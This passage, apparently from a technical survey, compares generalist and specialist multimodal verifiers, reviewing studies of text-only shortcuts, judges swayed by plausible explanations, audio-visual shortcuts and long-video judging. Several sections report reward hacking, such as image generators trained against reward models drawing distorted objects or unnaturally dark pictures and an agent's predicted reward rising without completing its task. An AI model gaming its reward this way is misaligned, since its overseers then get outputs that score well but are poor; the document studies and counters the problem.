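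The table should compare the models with simple strategies such as always answering "true", always preferring the longer answer or never declaring a tie. These often score well above random guessing, and a verifier that barely beats them has learned little that the publisher can use. People should take the same test under the same conditions, because a verifier can't be expected to agree with the labels more often than careful people do.

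Publishing item-by-item verdicts would be more useful than reporting scores to another decimal place. Suppose two verifiers judge the same 400 captions, and one is right on 16 more than the other, a lead of 4 points. If each is about 75% accurate, the difference between two separate tests of this size would have a sampling error of about 3 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. But if the published verdicts show that the verifiers disagree on only 60 captions, with the first right on 38 and the second on 22, the same 400 captions give much stronger evidence of a real difference, because two equally good verifiers would produce a split at least that uneven only about 5% of the time.

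The developers should also list the sources of the training and test data, search for images and prompts that appear in both, and report separate scores for test items from sources absent from the training data. They should name the models that produced the candidate outputs, so that readers can see when a judge is grading its own outputs. If the verifier will decide which outputs need a human check, they should also report its calibration for each task.

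No public benchmark can include the publisher's own criteria, so the publisher should label a sample of its own pictures, clips and captions before relying on a verifier. With 200 pairs per task and an accuracy of 75%, the sampling error is about 3 points. This is too imprecise to separate two good verifiers, but precise enough to show that a verifier can't judge clips.

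## Judging without the evidence, and reward hacking

A verifier can do well on a test without using the image, as the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench suggested. If it has learned to mark down long, rambling captions because they often contain invented details, it will also reject a long caption that is accurate and approve a short one that gets a kite's colour wrong.

### How the text gives away the label

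*The Devil Is in the Details* measured this effect on three datasets of preferences between answers about images: VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. It trained a verifier on each dataset, starting from InternVL2-8B, and tested each verifier on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset, and 68.1% when they came from different ones.

The team then trained and tested a verifier without images. On pairs from the team's own dataset, it was only 1.2 points less accurate than a verifier that had images in both training and testing. A verifier trained with images lost 2.8 points of accuracy when the team hid them during the test. In these datasets, the text alone was enough to predict most of the labels.

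POVID is the clearest case. Its developers made the rejected answers by adding invented content to good ones, often producing descriptions unrelated to the question. The verifier trained on POVID got every POVID test pair right, but its accuracy on other datasets fell as low as 47.8%. Length is one cue, since the preferred answer is the longer one in 32% of POVID's pairs and 68% of RLHF-V's. Learning to favor short answers from POVID therefore lowers accuracy on RLHF-V. But text-only verifiers stayed almost as accurate after the team balanced the lengths, so they must also have used subtler cues.

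To repair this, the team trained a text-only twin alongside the verifier and used the two losses to weight each training pair:

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L + L_{\text{text}}}$$

If the verifier's loss on a pair is 0.4 and the twin's is 1.2, the pair gets a weight of 0.75. If the twin's loss is only 0.1, because the text reveals the label, the weight drops to 0.2. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and accuracy on familiar ones fell by 1.2 points.

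The repair also made the verifier better at selecting answers. InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet without selection. When the ordinary verifier trained on RLHF-V picked the best of 64 answers, the score fell to 39.9. With the repaired verifier, it rose above the baseline to 44.5.

### Testing whether the image matters

A verifier can be tested for this problem by keeping the output the same and changing the image. The publisher could show it the caption "A girl in a red coat lets go of a blue kite" twice, once with the original photograph and once with a copy in which the kite is green. The caption is right only for the original. A verifier that ignores the image gives the same verdict both times, so its accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%, however well it reads the text.

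Hiding the image is simpler than replacing it because it needs no second picture, but the result is harder to interpret. If accuracy barely falls, the test doesn't require the image. The verifier may still use the image when it has one, since text and image often support the same verdict.

A complementary test keeps the image and the answer fixed and changes the text around the answer. If the verifier is checking the answer against the image, its verdict shouldn't change.

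### Plausible explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) ran this second test on 14 models in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Their main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke invented answers. Each question has one fixed candidate answer, and 96 of these answers are wrong. The judges saw the image and the answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer.

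| Text added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The size of the drop depends on the share of wrong answers. If 90% of the candidate answers had been wrong, a plain justification would have lowered accuracy by about 10 points at the same rejection rates.

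Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (*d′*) from its readiness to reject (*c*). If *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected, *R* the share of right answers rejected, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W) + z(R)]$$

For the averages in the table, a plain justification moves *d′* from 0.54 to 0.61 and *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they accepted answers more readily. Calculating the two measures for each judge separately gives the same result.

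Generic filler text had almost no effect, and reasoning borrowed from a different question made the judges reject more answers. The shift therefore seems to depend on text that supports the particular answer. When a plausible explanation was added, the judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

The open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average, while the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rose slightly. Being able to answer a question didn't fully protect judges from persuasive text. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive text lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

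Visual aids can mislead judges in the same way. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when the answers came without an explanation and 57.5% when they came with one. Adding a red box around the object the answer named lowered the rate further, to 50.3%. A box is useful evidence when a rule compares it with a known correct box, as in OmniVerifier-M1's training, but a judge may treat any box as support for the answer.

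Cai and colleagues also tried changing the judge's instructions. Telling the judge to be conservative increased its rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having it answer the question first increased rejection by 13%. If these are relative increases on a rejection rate of about 30%, they recover only part of the loss. The effect varied by model, from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of one point for InternVL3.5-8B. If only the answer matters, the publisher can avoid the problem by removing the explanation before judging. That doesn't work for a caption, because the text is the output being judged.

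### Seeing a fault and ignoring it

A judge may approve a wrong caption because it misread the photograph, or because it read the photograph correctly but didn't use that information. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these causes. They changed one visual detail, such as a colour or a count, in correct answers and asked the judge to choose between the original and altered versions. They also asked the judge directly about that detail.

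| Judge | Misread the image | Read it correctly but failed to prefer the right answer | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge after the repair | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

In both untreated judges, more than half of the errors came after the judge had answered the direct question correctly, so better visual perception alone would still leave many errors. A few of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

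The repair uses three versions of each answer: the correct one, one with a wrong visual detail, and one with both a wrong detail and faulty reasoning. The judge is trained with GRPO to rank them in that order, and its reward depends on how many edits would turn its ranking into the correct one. The test used the same kind of altered answers as the training, so the fall from 23.5% to 14.3% may overstate the improvement on naturally occurring mistakes.

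*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related bias toward the more informative answer, even when the judge can detect that the answer conflicts with the image. The paper's method, BIRCH, has the judge correct the candidate answers, then compare each with the corrected version. For the publisher's vivid caption, the corrected version would leave out the dog, so mentioning a dog would no longer look like extra information. The method can't help when the judge wrongly detects a dog in the image. BIRCH reduced the bias by up to 17% and improved performance by up to 9.8%.

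### When the picture outweighs the sound

Models that take both images and sound have another shortcut available, because a clip's picture often reveals what it sounds like. In September 2026, Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, tested this by swapping. They took two clips with different answers to a question such as "Is there a cello sound?" and combined each clip's picture with each clip's sound. They then measured how far swapping the sound changed the model's preference between the answers (*E*<sub>A</sub>), and how far swapping the picture did (*E*<sub>V</sub>):

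$$\text{Shortcut Index} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|}$$

The index should be zero for questions about sound, but it was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o-2.6, so the picture influenced their answers about as much as the sound did. This test had the models answer questions rather than judge responses. However, MiniCPM-o-2.6 is the starting model for Omni-Reward's discriminative verifier, whose training data contained no audio. It is unknown whether the verifier inherited this reliance on the picture.

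The imbalance can also enter through the reward. In one experiment, a judge gave equally weighted scores to the policy model's descriptions of what it saw and heard. The judge awarded the visual score about three times as often as the audio score. After 1,000 training steps, the picture had more influence on answers about sound, while the sound's influence had not changed. However, the index rose by only 0.019, and ordinary GRPO without this judge also increased the picture's influence.

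Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence under GRPO, as the summed picture and caption scores showed earlier. Suppose a judge awards the visual point to 30% of responses and the audio point to 10%. If responses are sampled in groups of eight, the visual points would differ within 94% of groups, but the audio points would differ within only 57%. This could happen even with a fair judge, since the policy model's audio descriptions may have been worse. In one published example, the audio description was empty.

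Ma and Lin repaired the answering model by training it on the swapped clips. The correct answer to a question about sound always matched the sound, so the model couldn't predict it from the picture. On held-out test questions, the index fell from 0.56 to 0.22, a reduction of 59.9%. When picture and sound disagreed, the model's answers followed the sound 13.7 points more often. The same clips could provide training examples for a verifier, but Ma and Lin didn't try this.

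### Evidence buried in long video

With very long video, a judge may never receive the relevant evidence. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) contains 630 pairs of answers about video collections of roughly 100 hours each. Every question requires evidence from two separate parts of a collection. The wrong answers misstate visual details, such as a colour or a gesture, that the transcript shouldn't reveal.

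The judges receive 128 frames per question, or one every 47 minutes if the frames are spread evenly over 100 hours. The evidence in each part lasts between 1 and 7.5 minutes, so the chance that one of these frames falls within it is between 2% and 16%. Choosing frames by their similarity to the question improved accuracy by up to 10.5 points, but the best search method found the right segments only 37.9% of the time.

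The best of 17 judges chose the intended answer in 75.4% of pairs, while people agreed with it in 93.0% of a 152-pair sample. Judges fine-tuned on short videos did no better than chance, and some did worse. Some weaker judges reversed about half of their verdicts when the two answers changed places. The publisher can detect these reversals by running each comparison in both orders, then send inconsistent results to an editor.

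Judges probably reached some correct verdicts without relying on the video. The developers discarded a set of five answers only if two text-only models both recovered its exact order, which a random guesser would do once in 120 tries. A text-only judge could therefore still beat chance on many of the remaining pairs. Judges given only the transcript scored only 2 to 7 points lower than judges also given frames, which suggests that the text still contains clues.

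The scores may also make small judges look worse than they are. The developers kept only pairs that at least one of two small open models got wrong, which makes the test harder for similar models.

### How training magnifies a blind spot

A fault that a verifier ignores doesn't automatically become more common in training. It spreads if it tends to accompany something the verifier rewards. Suppose training penalizes the policy model for moving away from its starting point *π*₀, with strength *β*. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

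$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If one picture in ten has a distorted hand, and distorted pictures score *δ* higher than undistorted ones, perhaps because busier scenes score well, training multiplies the odds of distortion by *e*<sup>*δ*/*β*</sup>. The share of distorted pictures stays at 10% if *δ* is zero but rises to 45% if *δ* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.1. A bias of 0.2 might barely affect the verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of pictures.

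*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports such effects in the image generator Janus-Pro-1B. Training it on HPS, which predicts human preferences, produced over-saturated colours. Training it on Grounding DINO, an object detector, or on ORM, which checks whether the image matches the prompt, produced simpler scenes. With each of these rewards, and with HPS and Grounding DINO combined, the generator drew distorted or duplicated objects.

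The team then used several reward models to score 202 pairs of images. In each pair, one image had visible distortions and the other did not.

| Reward model | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Distorted image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

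UnifiedReward, the only generalist verifier in the table, usually scored the undistorted image higher when its scores differed. But it gave both images the same score in nearly half of the pairs, and a tie does not penalize the generator for the distortion.

To counter this reward hacking, the team built ArtifactReward, which uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The team used about 200 images to optimize the question given to Qwen. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS during training raised the generator's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Even without ArtifactReward, all the trained generators scored higher on realism than the original model (0.36), despite the conspicuous faults caused by reward hacking.

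A generalist verifier can also introduce its own bias. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), Wang, Li and other developers of UnifiedReward used its scores to train an image generator. The scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark.

They blame GRPO's rescaling, which magnifies tiny differences between scores. A slight bias towards dark pictures can therefore influence training as much as an obvious difference in quality.

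Their fix compares the pictures in pairs and uses each picture's share of wins as its reward. They report less reward hacking and an overall gain of 5.84 points on their own benchmark, which uses a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as its judge. Pairwise comparison removes accidental differences in scores, but not a consistent preference. If the verifier always picks the darker of two otherwise equal pictures, darker pictures still get higher rewards.

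Reward hacking occurs in agent tasks as well as image tasks. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent learning a task called Assemble-Nut, where a vision-language model used the agent's observations to judge whether it had succeeded. The model often marked the task as successful too early, and the predicted reward rose during training even though the agent never completed the task.

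### Training runs without visible hacking

*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) reports no clear evidence of reward hacking in a model trained with reinforcement learning to write code for short animations. Three vision-language models answered 4 to 12 questions about each video and voted on the reward, and the team used different models for the final test. People agreed with the automatic verdicts on 88.2% of videos before reinforcement learning and 88.7% after it. Hacking would normally lower this agreement, so the team's conclusion seems fair.

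In Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics experiment, the gap between the judge's rewards and the correct answers also stayed stable over 25,600 samples. That run lasted only 100 steps, though, and mathematical answers have fewer superficial features to exploit than pictures do.

*RewardDance* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, makes the stronger claim that large reward models for images and video resist hacking. Its evidence is that their scores stay varied throughout training. Varied scores show that the generator hasn't settled on one kind of output, but not that the outputs with high scores are good, so they can't rule out hacking. For video, *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the reward model's training loss to handle ties, as part of a wider method, and reports better results on physical plausibility and deformed subjects.

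### One blind spot across every task

A publisher with separate verifiers can use one to train its image generator and another to test it. If each verifier misses 20% of faults and their errors are independent, 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If the publisher uses the same verifier for both jobs, the second check repeats the errors of the first, and 20% of faults still get through.

Training a generator against a judge makes the problem worse by raising the share of faults the judge misses. Suppose the generator's pictures contain 1,000 faults, of which the judge detects 800. Training removes 90% of the detected faults and none of the other 200, so 280 remain. The judge now detects 80, a 90% improvement by its count, although the true improvement is 72%. It misses 200 of the 280 remaining faults, or 71%, up from 20%. A second judge that also misses 20% of faults, but independently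 of the first, would detect 800 before training and 224 after, which gives the correct 72%.

A blind spot in a generalist verifier can affect every task at once. If the publisher's only verifier overlooks distorted hands, it may reward images and videos that contain them and fail to penalize captions that misdescribe them. A specialist verifier's blind spot affects only the task it judges, and the verifiers for other tasks may have different blind spots.

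But separate verifiers don't necessarily make independent errors. If two judges each miss 20% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same fault 12% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM work in different ways, yet training on any of them produced distorted objects. Two generalists may also share training data, as UnifiedReward and Omni-Reward do.

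The study by Cai and colleagues contains a more direct sign of shared error. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the candidate answers in the main set. As a judge, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones when judging each answer alone, the lowest rate of the 14 models. General leniency explains part of this, because it also accepted right answers readily, but a model that misreads a chart when answering will probably misread it again when judging.

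A generalist verifier may have fewer blind spots because its training is more varied. A shortcut that works on one dataset often fails on another. For example, POVID and RLHF-V have opposite length patterns, so a verifier trained on both is less likely to rely on length. But it may instead learn to recognize each kind of example and apply a different shortcut to each. Adding more kinds of task also doesn't help if none of the training labels penalizes the fault. UnifiedReward was trained on four task families, and it still overlooked distortions and rewarded dark pictures.

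The evidence for targeted examples is stronger. Park and colleagues reduced errors by training on altered visual details, and Hong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could detect many distortions when asked about them directly. That model hadn't been trained as a verifier, so some blind spots come from the question rather than the model's vision. A generalist that accepts written criteria could check every picture and clip for distorted hands, but only if someone knows to include that criterion. No one appears to have compared a generalist with specialists trained on the same data to see which has fewer blind spots after a policy model has trained against them.

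## Generalist and specialist verifiers compared

Researchers can compare a generalist verifier with specialists by checking how often each verifier's verdicts match human judgments. They can also train models on each verifier's scores and see which models improve most. A verifier that does well on one comparison may not do well on the other.

### Accuracy on the same tests

Jin and colleagues tested several kinds of verifier on Omni-RewardBench. HPSv2 and PickScore are older specialists that score generated images, and GPT-4o is a general model prompted to judge. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ties counted.

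| Verifier | Text answers | Answers about images | Answers about video | Generated images | Generated video | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 43.41 | 45.27 | 44.70 | 63.85 | 64.65 | 55.02 |
| PickScore | 42.93 | 43.56 | 46.95 | 60.12 | 66.92 | 51.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.19 | 53.22 | 69.53 | 59.72 | 70.32 | 42.36 |
| Omni-Reward (discriminative) | 75.30 | 60.23 | 68.85 | 58.35 | 64.08 | 58.95 |
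| GPT-4o | 78.18 | 61.74 | 69.30 | 59.33 | 65.03 | 69.87 |

HPSv2 scored highest in the study on generated images, and UnifiedReward scored highest on generated video. Omni-Reward handles more tasks than either, but it scored 5.5 points below HPSv2 on images and 6.2 points below UnifiedReward on video.

HPSv2 ranks first, but its 1.4-point lead over Gemini 1.5 Flash is smaller than the sampling error of each score, which is about 2 points. Some of the benchmark's images also come from HPDv2, a dataset related to HPSv2's training. Familiarity with these images may have helped HPSv2, but it can't fully explain the result, because Omni-Reward trained on 59,000 pairs from HPDv2 and has the lowest image score in the table. Separate scores for the HPDv2 images and the rest would show how much the overlap helped.

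HPSv2 performs at about chance on text, choosing correctly in 49.2% of pairs when ties are excluded. Because HPSv2 is an image scorer, this would matter only to someone who used it to judge text. Its 54.0% average over seven tasks is therefore a poor measure of its value as one of several specialists.

UnifiedReward has a similar weakness on tasks outside its training. It wasn't trained on edited images, and it judges only 46.9% of edited-image pairs correctly, excluding ties, which is slightly worse than chance. Its starting model got 43.5%, so training on four other task families hardly helped. On text answers, training raised accuracy only from 66.7% to 68.6%. A publisher that needs to check edits can't assume that a verifier for "generation and understanding" will judge them reliably.

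Wang and colleagues compared UnifiedReward with published specialists on other benchmarks and got better results for the generalist. This table leaves out ties.

| Test | Best published specialist | UnifiedReward's model trained on this task only | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 68.4 (HPSv2) | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| Generated video (GenAI-Bench) | 73.3 (VideoReward) | 69.4 | 77.2 |
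| Generated video (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 73.9 (VideoReward) | 62.4 | 79.3 |

The single-task versions are useful for studying transfer, but they are weaker than the specialists available to download. On generated images, UnifiedReward leads its own single-task version by 6.9 points and HPSv2 by 2.5. On VideoGen-RewardBench, it leads its single-task version by 16.9 points and VideoReward by 5.4. The lead over VideoReward is still good evidence for the generalist, because VideoReward's developers built the benchmark.

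Differences in model size complicate the comparison for images. HPSv2 and PickScore are built on CLIP, a much smaller kind of model than the 7-billion-parameter one behind UnifiedReward. The ranking also changes with the benchmark, as HPSv2 scores 4.1 points higher than UnifiedReward on Omni-RewardBench's images but lower on GenAI-Bench's.

Jin and colleagues tested no text-only reward model, so their results don't include a direct comparison between a generalist and a text specialist. The closest substitute is a version of their own model trained only on text pairs. It judged text about as well as the full Omni-Reward, so adding images and video did not visibly harm text judging. But both versions started from a multimodal model and were trained on far fewer text pairs than a dedicated text model such as Skywork-Reward-V2.

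### Newer specialists against newer general models

Two projects from 2026 trained specialists for kinds of video that are difficult for general judges. *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies world models that generate video in response to camera commands such as "move forward" or "turn left". Its verifier judges which of two videos follows the commands better and which looks better. Several of the developers had also built UnifiedReward, but they trained a specialist for this task.

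WorldReward cuts each pair of videos into segments of four actions. For each segment, its input is the source image, a grid of frames from both videos, and close-ups of the change that each action produced. It picks a winner or a tie for each segment, and a vote across segments decides the overall result. Judging by segment keeps a half-second wrong turn from being overlooked in a long clip.

The team tested it on 760 pairs with human labels. Guessing would get 33%, because a tie is one of the three possible answers.

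| Verifier | Follows the commands | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldReward | 77.6 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2 | 79.9 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 | 80.1 | 60.8 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | – | 64.3 | 49.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | – | 66.1 | 38.8 |
| HPSv3 (single images) | – | 73.7 | – |
| DepthAnything3 (camera path) | 70.5 | – | – |

The two trained generalists did worse on appearance than HPSv3, which scores frames one at a time. Ties may explain part of the gap, since UnifiedReward-Think's later training included none. But the model scored 38.8% on motion, which is close to chance, even though the clips are a kind of generated video, which it was trained to judge.

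WorldReward's lead over GPT-5.5 is small by comparison and may not hold elsewhere, because the test videos come from largely the same group of generators as the training videos. In a later test on 200 new pairs, WorldReward agreed with 70.3% of human judgments about the commands and GPT-5.5 with 69.1%. For visual quality, the figures were 72.9% and 72.0%. These differences are well within the margins of error. But WorldReward has only 9 billion parameters, so a developer can run it locally thousands of times during training.

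Better labels account for most of the specialist's gains. A version trained only to imitate Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments averaged 68.7% over the three criteria, about the same as Gemini itself (68.9%). GPT-5.5 then re-examined each judgment by opening the relevant frames one after another, and training on the corrected labels raised the average to 75.9%. Human review of the proposed corrections raised it to 77.3%. A generalist could presumably learn from the same corrected labels, but nobody has tried training one on them.

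*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier for generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. The verifier scores each video separately for physical plausibility and for following the instruction. The two scores can differ a lot, for example when a gripper moves realistically but towards the wrong cup.

On 800 videos, RoboJudge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.719, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 0.630, and RoboJudge's starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, 0.401.

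Part of the gap between RoboJudge and Gemini reflects the scoring scale. The overall correlation pools physics and instruction scores, so a judge that is much harsher on physics than on instructions loses agreement even if it ranks the videos well on each. Averaging the two separate correlations narrows the gap from 0.089 to 0.050, with RoboJudge at 0.710 and Gemini at 0.660. RoboJudge also learned from scores that the same pool of annotators had reviewed, which helped it match their scale. That match is useful to a publisher that needs a pass mark, but not to one that only picks the better of two clips.

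Other specialists did badly on the robot videos. PhyJudge, which judges physical plausibility in ordinary video, reached 0.489, and VideoScore2 reached 0.202. Several models built for robotics did no better than VideoScore2. Specialist training carried over better in the other direction, from robot videos to ordinary ones. Training on robot videos raised Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings of physical plausibility in ordinary videos from 0.179 to 0.346, which is still low.

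### Training other models with UnifiedReward

The generalist's advantage shrinks further when the verdicts are used to train another model. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B to answer questions about images. They built two sets of preference pairs from the same source of images and questions, one with UnifiedReward and the other with LLaVA-Critic, which specializes in judging such answers.

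| Test | Before training | With LLaVA-Critic | With UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 90.3 | 100.3 | 101.4 |
| WildVision | 54.9 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench Wilder | 67.8 | 71.6 | 75.0 |
| LiveBench | 77.1 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MathVista | 62.6 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| TextVQA | 80.1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |

The specialist, LLaVA-Critic, produced at least about 90% of the generalist UnifiedReward's gain on LLaVA-Bench, WildVision and LiveBench, and about half on LLaVA-Bench Wilder. However, LLaVA-Critic is a much weaker judge. It scores 46.9% on VLRewardBench, which is worse than guessing, while UnifiedReward scores 66.1%.

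A likely reason is that building preference pairs is easier than scoring well on the benchmark. UnifiedReward's pipeline takes the best and worst of ten answers, which usually differ a good deal, while the benchmark consists of difficult pairs and mostly tests for invented content. A verifier can be unreliable when two answers are close in quality and still separate a good answer from a poor one. Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy may therefore be choosing based on a difference that barely affects the trained model.

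Training LLaVA-Video-7B on UnifiedReward's verdicts about video answers raised its accuracy on MSRVTT, where GPT-3.5 graded open-ended answers, from 52.8% to 65.0%. Training on an earlier set of preference pairs gave 56.8%. On three multiple-choice tests, which need no judge, the gains from UnifiedReward's verdicts were only 0.2 to 1.4 points, and a competing method (TPO) did slightly better on two of them. The training data contained no multiple-choice questions, so the model may have learned to write better answers without understanding the videos better. It may also have learned to write answers that a language model grades highly.

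The outcome measures for image generation are themselves reward models. In the SDXL experiment mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues also tried preference pairs chosen by GPT-4o, and scored the images with HPSv2 and ImageReward as well as PickScore.

| Source of the preference pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SDXL before training) | 57.82 | 32.61 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 59.12 | 32.98 | 0.92 |
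| Verifier trained only on generated images | 66.12 | 33.46 | 1.04 |
| UnifiedReward | 68.28 | 34.46 | 1.09 |

The generalist ranks first on all three measures, but how much its breadth adds depends on the measure. The image-only verifier achieved about four-fifths of the generalist's gain on ImageReward and PickScore, but only 46% on HPSv2.

These numbers don't show that people would prefer the pictures, because all three measures were trained on human choices like those in UnifiedReward's training data and may share its biases. If UnifiedReward and the three measures all give slightly higher scores to rich colours, a generator trained on UnifiedReward will produce richer colours and score higher on every measure. The experiment needs a few hundred blind comparisons in which people choose between pictures from the generator trained on the image-only verifier and pictures from the one trained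 on UnifiedReward.

How the developer uses a verifier seems to matter more than whether it is a generalist. When UnifiedReward selected SDXL's training pairs by pairwise comparison alone, the PickScore result was 62.94. Using single scores alone gave 60.89, and combining both steps gave 68.28. The image-only verifier reached 66.12 with both steps, which is higher than the generalist reached with either step alone.

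Wang and colleagues also used UnifiedReward with GRPO to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Training with the specialists HPSv2 and PickScore lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 34.40 to 33.35 and 33.61 respectively. With UnifiedReward the score was almost unchanged at 34.43, and scores for aesthetics and human preference rose more than with either specialist. One possible reason is that UnifiedReward's training data includes labels for which elements of a prompt an image contains. But the experiment didn't include an image-only version of UnifiedReward, so the advantage could come entirely from its larger model or better labels rather than from training on other tasks. The measures could also miss faults such as the unnatural darkness that some of the same developers later found in pictures from generators trained on UnifiedReward's scores.

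WorldReward provides a stronger test of a reward because people judged the results. An earlier system, WorldCompass, trained a world model on two separate rewards, one that estimated the camera's path and one from HPSv3 for the look of single frames. WorldReward replaced both with its own verifier's two verdicts and kept the rest of the training the same. On long videos with combined commands, the share of actions executed correctly rose from 54.8% to 56.4%, and the HPSv3 score rose from 0.73 to 1.02, even though only the earlier model had trained on HPSv3 directly.

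In a blind comparison of 200 pairs, people preferred the new model's visual quality in 48.9% of judgments and WorldCompass's in 25.2%, and the rest were ties. For following commands, they preferred the new model in 39.8% and WorldCompass in 34.8%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few pairs. HPSv3 does not assess how one frame leads to the next, and colours and textures drifted in WorldCompass's videos. A verifier that takes a sequence of frames as input can penalize this drift. The result supports judging related requirements together, but WorldReward is still a specialist for this one task.

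### Letting the verifier direct repairs

OmniVerifier can improve an image without training the generator. In Zhang and colleagues' method, OmniVerifier-TTS, a model generates an image and the verifier compares it with the prompt. If the verifier finds a fault, it writes an editing instruction, such as "make the kite blue", and the generator edits the image. The loop stops when the verifier finds no fault or after ten rounds.

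The team ran the same loop with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model OmniVerifier started from. This comparison separates the benefit of the loop from the benefit of training the verifier. T2I-ReasonBench has prompts that require some interpretation, such as idioms. GenEval++ tests combinations of colours, counts and positions.

| Generator and test | Alone | Untrained verifier | OmniVerifier | Share of the gain without verifier training |
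|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, T2I-ReasonBench | 55.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 51% |
| GPT-Image-1, T2I-ReasonBench | 76.8 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 40% |
| Qwen-Image, GenEval++ | 0.675 | 0.682 | 0.718 | 16% |
| GPT-Image-1, GenEval++ | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.721 | 13% |

Verifier training accounts for half of Qwen-Image's gain on T2I-ReasonBench and almost all of the gain on GenEval++. This difference is plausible because GenEval++ tests nearly the same things as OmniVerifier's training data, namely objects, attributes and relations. With the untrained verifier, Qwen-Image's counting score fell from 0.900 to 0.850, presumably because the verifier "corrected" pictures that already had the right number of objects.

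The GenEval++ gains come from a small number of images. The category scores are multiples of 1/40, which suggests 40 prompts per category and 280 in all. Qwen-Image would then get 189 prompts right on its own, 191 with the untrained verifier and 201 with OmniVerifier.

These results support training a verifier, but they don't compare a generalist with specialists. An object detector that counts kites might direct repairs on GenEval++ just as well. When Zhang and colleagues extended the loop to mazes and robots stacking blocks, they trained verifiers on data for those tasks, so the "universal" verifier became a set of specialists built by the same method.

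### Judging sound and picture together

Separate verifiers have a basic limitation when an output's quality depends on how its parts fit together. Suppose the publisher adds sound to its kite clip and has two pictures and two soundtracks. The picture of a kite tugging in a gale should go with the howling wind, and the picture of a kite hanging in a light breeze should go with the quiet waves.

Let *p* be the score from a verifier that sees only the picture, and *s* the score from one that hears only the sound. However the two verifiers score, the totals obey

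$$[p(\text{gale}) + s(\text{howl})] + [p(\text{breeze}) + s(\text{waves})] = [p(\text{gale}) + s(\text{waves})] + [p(\text{breeze}) + s(\text{howl})]$$

The two well-matched clips have the same total score as the two mismatched ones, so they cannot both beat both mismatched clips, no matter how accurate the verifiers are or how the publisher weights them. Ranking both matched clips higher requires at least one verifier that receives both picture and sound.

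Developers who use separate rewards include such a check. According to *VA-Judger*, OmniNFT, a method for training generators of video with sound, adds up five rewards. VideoAlign and HPSv3 score the video, Audiobox Aesthetics scores the audio, CLAP compares the sound with the prompt, and DeSync measures whether sound and picture are synchronized. The calm kite with a howling wind would lose points on CLAP if the prompt mentioned a light breeze. If the prompt didn't mention the weather, and the howl rose and fell in time with the kite's movements, all five rewards could be high.

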